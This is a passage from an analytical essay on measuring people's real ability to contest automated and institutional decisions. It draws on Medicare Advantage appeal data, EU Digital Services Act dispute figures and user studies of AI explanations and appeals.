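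Reversal rates also vary too much between insurers and types of care to carry over from one group of patients to another. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 1.6 per cent of denials at the insurer Kaiser and won 51 per cent of those appeals. At Centene, they won 95.5 per cent. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and insurers overturned 95 per cent of those. For other kinds of care, a companion report found that insurers overturned 36 per cent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to ASHE, a US society for health care engineers.

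One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing facility requests, and insurers overturned 97 per cent of its denials on appeal. naviHealth is the UnitedHealth subsidiary whose managers expected staff to keep patients' stays close to an algorithm's prediction. These denials were refusals to admit people at all, so the 97 per cent doesn't show how well the algorithm predicted the length of a stay.

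HHS OIG rightly concluded that the 95 per cent "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". The figure is a good reason to check a sample of those denials, but it doesn't show how many of them were wrong.

The newest figures, for 2025, are less informative in one respect, because a US rule now requires insurers to publish the percentage of appealed denials they overturn, but not the number of appeals. An insurer can report 100 per cent after granting its only appeal, or zero after receiving none. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of standard requests and overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials, but nobody can calculate from these percentages what share of people appealed.

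The fall from 80.7 to 67 per cent does not show that appeals became less successful. KFF calculated the later figure from fewer insurers and weighted each insurer's percentage by its membership. Suppose two insurers have equal membership, and members win 900 of 1,000 appeals at one and 20 of 50 at the other. Members won 88 per cent of appeals overall, but the average weighted by membership is 65 per cent.

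One comparison in the 2025 data may help with designing a procedure. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Two other kinds of US health plan have no automatic outside review, and their insurers overturned a smaller share of appealed denials than Medicare Advantage insurers did: 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. KFF reports that the inspector general's office suggested insurers look more carefully at an appeal when they know an outsider will see it next. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the plans cover different people.

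### Winning an appeal against a platform

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge what online platforms do with their posts and accounts. They can complain to the platform and can also take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision does not bind the platform. In the law's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

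Platforms' reversal rates have the same weakness as the insurers'. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, published on a personal website, adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 46.2 per cent for TikTok and 9.6 per cent for YouTube. YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok or correct fewer of them, or its users may complain about different things.

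YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for what it considered clearly unfounded complaints. If some of those people had a good case, or if others heard about the suspensions and did not complain, the complaint figures would no longer include them.

Few people go further. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes submitted to independent bodies in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5 per cent went against the platform. But a decision against a platform doesn't always mean that someone examined the case. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), from one of these independent bodies, covers the year to March 2026:

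| Decision | Number |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 |
| Disagreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 |
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

Users won 59 per cent of the cases that the body could review, or 88 per cent if default decisions are included. The first figure is a better guide to how often platforms were wrong in disputed cases, but it leaves out most of the people who complained. More than 5,000 eligible disputes were about suspended accounts, but by the end of the period the body had received the content it needed and made a decision in fewer than 150 of them.

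Someone who wins by default may get only a letter. Appeals Centre Europe says platforms still don't consistently report whether they have carried out its decisions, and that frustrated users write to it every week.

User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, has tracked what happens afterwards. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases. Yet people got what they had asked for in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7 per cent of cases against Meta's platforms. Two of the report's five authors work for User Rights and the others work for a company that sells moderation software, so all five have an interest in the system's growth, although they do publish the figures that make it look weak.

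Eder and colleagues describe a second measure, the share of cases in which the platform does what the independent body recommended. It was about 90 per cent for TikTok and 13 per cent for Meta. This measure includes cases in which the body agrees with the platform and nothing changes. Suppose the body supports the platform in 50 cases out of 100 and the user in the other 50, and the platform ignores every decision in a user's favour. The measure would be 50 per cent, although the platform changed nothing for any user.

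### Measures for the five tests

Reversal figures measure only part of a person's control over a decision. The table lists possible measures for each of the five tests of control, from learning of the decision in time to getting errors repaired.

| The person | Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| learns of the decision in time | Share of refused people who knew while they could still act | Calls to a random sample of refused people |
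| gets information she can use | Share of people who spot a known error in their record | Trial notices containing an error |
| can start a process | Share of wrongly refused people who contest; share of complaints that reach a decision | The sample of unappealed refusals; the complaints log |
| can get the outcome changed | Correction rate; share of known errors that reviewers reverse | The same sample; test cases mixed into reviewers' work |
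| gets errors repaired | Share of successful complaints carried out on time; share of all the people affected by a fault whose cases the organisation corrects | Payment and account records; searches of the decision log |

The number of notices an organisation has sent is a tempting but poor substitute for the first measure, because it includes notices that people never saw. Michigan's unemployment agency could have reported a high number, although many of the people it accused of fraud never saw the questionnaire. A survey sent through the same channel as the notice only reaches people who check that channel, so the lender should telephone people it notified by email.

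Averages can also hide late answers. The median response time for standard Medicare Advantage requests was about a day in 2025, but that doesn't show how long the slower half took. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, but some disputes took three months. It would be more useful to report the share of people who got an answer before the flat, job or treatment was gone.

Tests of whether people can use a notice tend to make it look more useful than it is, because volunteers read what researchers give them. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people about a system that Amsterdam had designed to detect illegal holiday rentals. Participants saw a letter and a sheet of information about the system. A few said they wouldn't have read the sheet if the interview hadn't required it, and some raised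 concerns about the system only after reading the sheet. All the participants had university degrees. A lender that tests its notices on similar volunteers should expect its customers to find fewer errors than the volunteers do.

The number of complaints a procedure receives doesn't show how well it works, since a low number could mean few errors or a form that nobody can find. One solution is to file test complaints. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people facing abuse online, did this with very large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. It reported illegal content, used the platforms' internal complaint systems and then the independent bodies, and documented serious deficiencies. Campaigners know these procedures better than most people do, so if they can't get through one, others probably can't either, but a procedure that works for them may still be too hard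 for a beginner.

A low share of complaints reaching a decision can also mean that people are bringing them to the wrong place. User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of those because they fell outside the law's dispute procedure. Some of the people who brought these cases may have had good complaints, but a success rate that leaves out rejected complaints doesn't count them.

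The correction rate needs breaking down by group. Suppose our lender wrongly refuses 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Eight per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women appeal, and reviewers reverse 60 per cent of the appealed refusals in each group. The overall correction rate is still 3 per cent, but the lender corrects 48 errors for men and only 12 for women, even though its reviewers treat both groups alike.

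A lender that repairs faulty records should report the share it has corrected, because a large number of corrections may only mean that the fault affected many records. If 400 records contain false payments and our lender corrects only the 20 that people complained about, it should report 5 per cent. Similarly, a lender that reports how many people succeeded after following its advice about future applications should state separately how many refused people had no steps to follow, because the success figure leaves them out.

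An organisation that ties its managers' bonuses to any one of these measures will probably make that measure unreliable. For example, reviewers can raise the number of corrections by approving every appeal, so the lender would also need to check how many correct refusals the reviewers reversed.

### What people do with an explanation

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, wanted developers to measure what people do with an explanation. Most research on explanations measures what comes before that, such as whether an explanation describes the model accurately or whether people find it clear. The researchers interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers, for 72 minutes on average. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose, and the teachers imagined using one to place students in courses. Each participant looked at a mock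 screen with non-working buttons and described what they would do with the information on it.

The researchers sorted the answers into 12 kinds of information and 60 kinds of action, and counted how often each kind of action came up:

| Type of action | Example | Kinds | Times it came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of mind or understanding | Deciding to trust the system more | 30 | 2,190 |
| Use of the system | Asking it for more information | 13 | 200 |
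| Action outside the system | Calling a pharmacist | 17 | 270 |

About 82 per cent of the actions were mental. One doctor said they would trust the model more if they had information about its variables, and added, "I know that's not an active verb." Mansi and colleagues argue that such changes should count as actions because they affect what people do next. Our loan applicant, for example, has to realise that a payment isn't hers before she can dispute it. But a developer who adds the three types together could give a high score to an explanation that only makes people more comfortable with a wrong decision, so it would be safer to report each type separately.

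The counts describe what people said in interviews about an imagined case, not what they did. The participants were also users of the system, which made decisions about their patients and students. A doctor who distrusts a recommended dose can prescribe another, but our applicant can't approve her own loan. The study may therefore overstate what an explanation would let her do.

It still improves on the 2023 review by Mansi and Riedl, which listed seven ways to interact with the system and six things to do outside it. The doctors and teachers came up with 13 and 17, respectively. The two lists come from different methods, but the gap suggests that researchers had overlooked much of what people want to do, especially with other people, such as consulting a colleague or supporting someone else's decision.

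Information about how to get help led to more actions outside the system than any other kind of information. Participants wanted to know what would happen after they reported a problem, and how soon. One teacher would lose faith in a system that took a semester to correct an error, because students need their places now. Another, considering an accuracy of 95 per cent, asked, "But what happens to the other 5% that are not correct?" Fourteen interviews are too few to establish how to write a notice, but they suggest that a lender would help people more by adding a contact and a reply date than by adding detail about its model.

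### Feeling in control

Experiments on appeals mostly measure people's opinions. In the best known, participants rated Facebook's decisions no better when they could appeal. The loan experiment by Yurrita Semperena and colleagues is more informative because it varied several safeguards at once. Participants read that a bank's software had refused a loan to someone called Kim. The story had 24 versions, which differed in whether Kim got an explanation, whether an employee checked uncertain cases, what kind of appeal was available, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

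Appeals improved ratings of the procedure, while human oversight did not. Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, but ratings of the procedure more strongly predicted how fair people found the decision overall.

The ratings of individual statements are less encouraging. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated how far Kim had a voice in the process and how much influence Kim had over the outcome:

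| | No appeal | Appeal with new information | Appeal to a new human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Influence | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

An appeal improved these ratings, but they stayed below zero. The researchers had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. Neither type of appeal let Kim show new evidence to a new person. In the first, the same system reconsidered the case, and in the second, the reviewer saw only what Kim had already sent. Someone like our applicant, who has a bank statement and wants a person to read it, might give a higher rating to an appeal that allowed this.

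Participants in the experiment rated the offer of an appeal, but none of them appealed or learned how often appeals succeeded. A bank that rejected every appeal could therefore have received the same ratings as one that decided every appeal correctly.

In a second experiment, Yurrita Semperena and colleagues asked 223 people about the detection of illegal holiday rentals. This time, people thought better of the decision-maker's ability and intentions when a civil servant made the final decision using the software's output than when the software decided alone. Even so, the average rating of how much the decision-maker cared about the property owner was negative in both cases, at −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without. Whether the software used fixed rules or probabilities had no clear effect on its own, and neither did the source of its data.

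The two experiments may have had different results because the bank employee looked only at cases where the software was unsure, whereas the civil servant decided every case, or because the organisations were different. Neither experiment measured whether the human caught any mistakes. People may feel safer with a civil servant who follows the software when it is wrong, as many participants in studies of automation bias do.

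People's feelings of control are still worth measuring, because someone who expects nothing from an appeal is unlikely to make one. If better communication convinced wrongly refused people that the lender would listen, and the share who appealed rose from 5 to 10 per cent, the lender would correct twice as many errors. The lender would still have to count the corrections to know this.

To measure both felt and actual control, researchers could give 400 volunteers an invented loan record and a refusal based on one false entry. Half would receive a counterfactual explanation, such as the income that would have been enough. The other half would receive a list of the facts the lender used, each with a question asking whether it was correct. Everyone would have the same complaints form and the same reviewers. Afterwards, the researchers would ask people how much control they felt they had and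 count how many had got the decision reversed.

Suppose people with the counterfactual rated their control at 5 out of 7, and 20 of the 200 got their refusals reversed. Suppose also that people with the list rated theirs at 4, perhaps because checking the entries was tedious, but 120 of them got their refusals reversed. A lender that relied on the ratings would choose the counterfactual, and in a group of this size, 100 more people would be left with a wrong refusal than if it had chosen the list.
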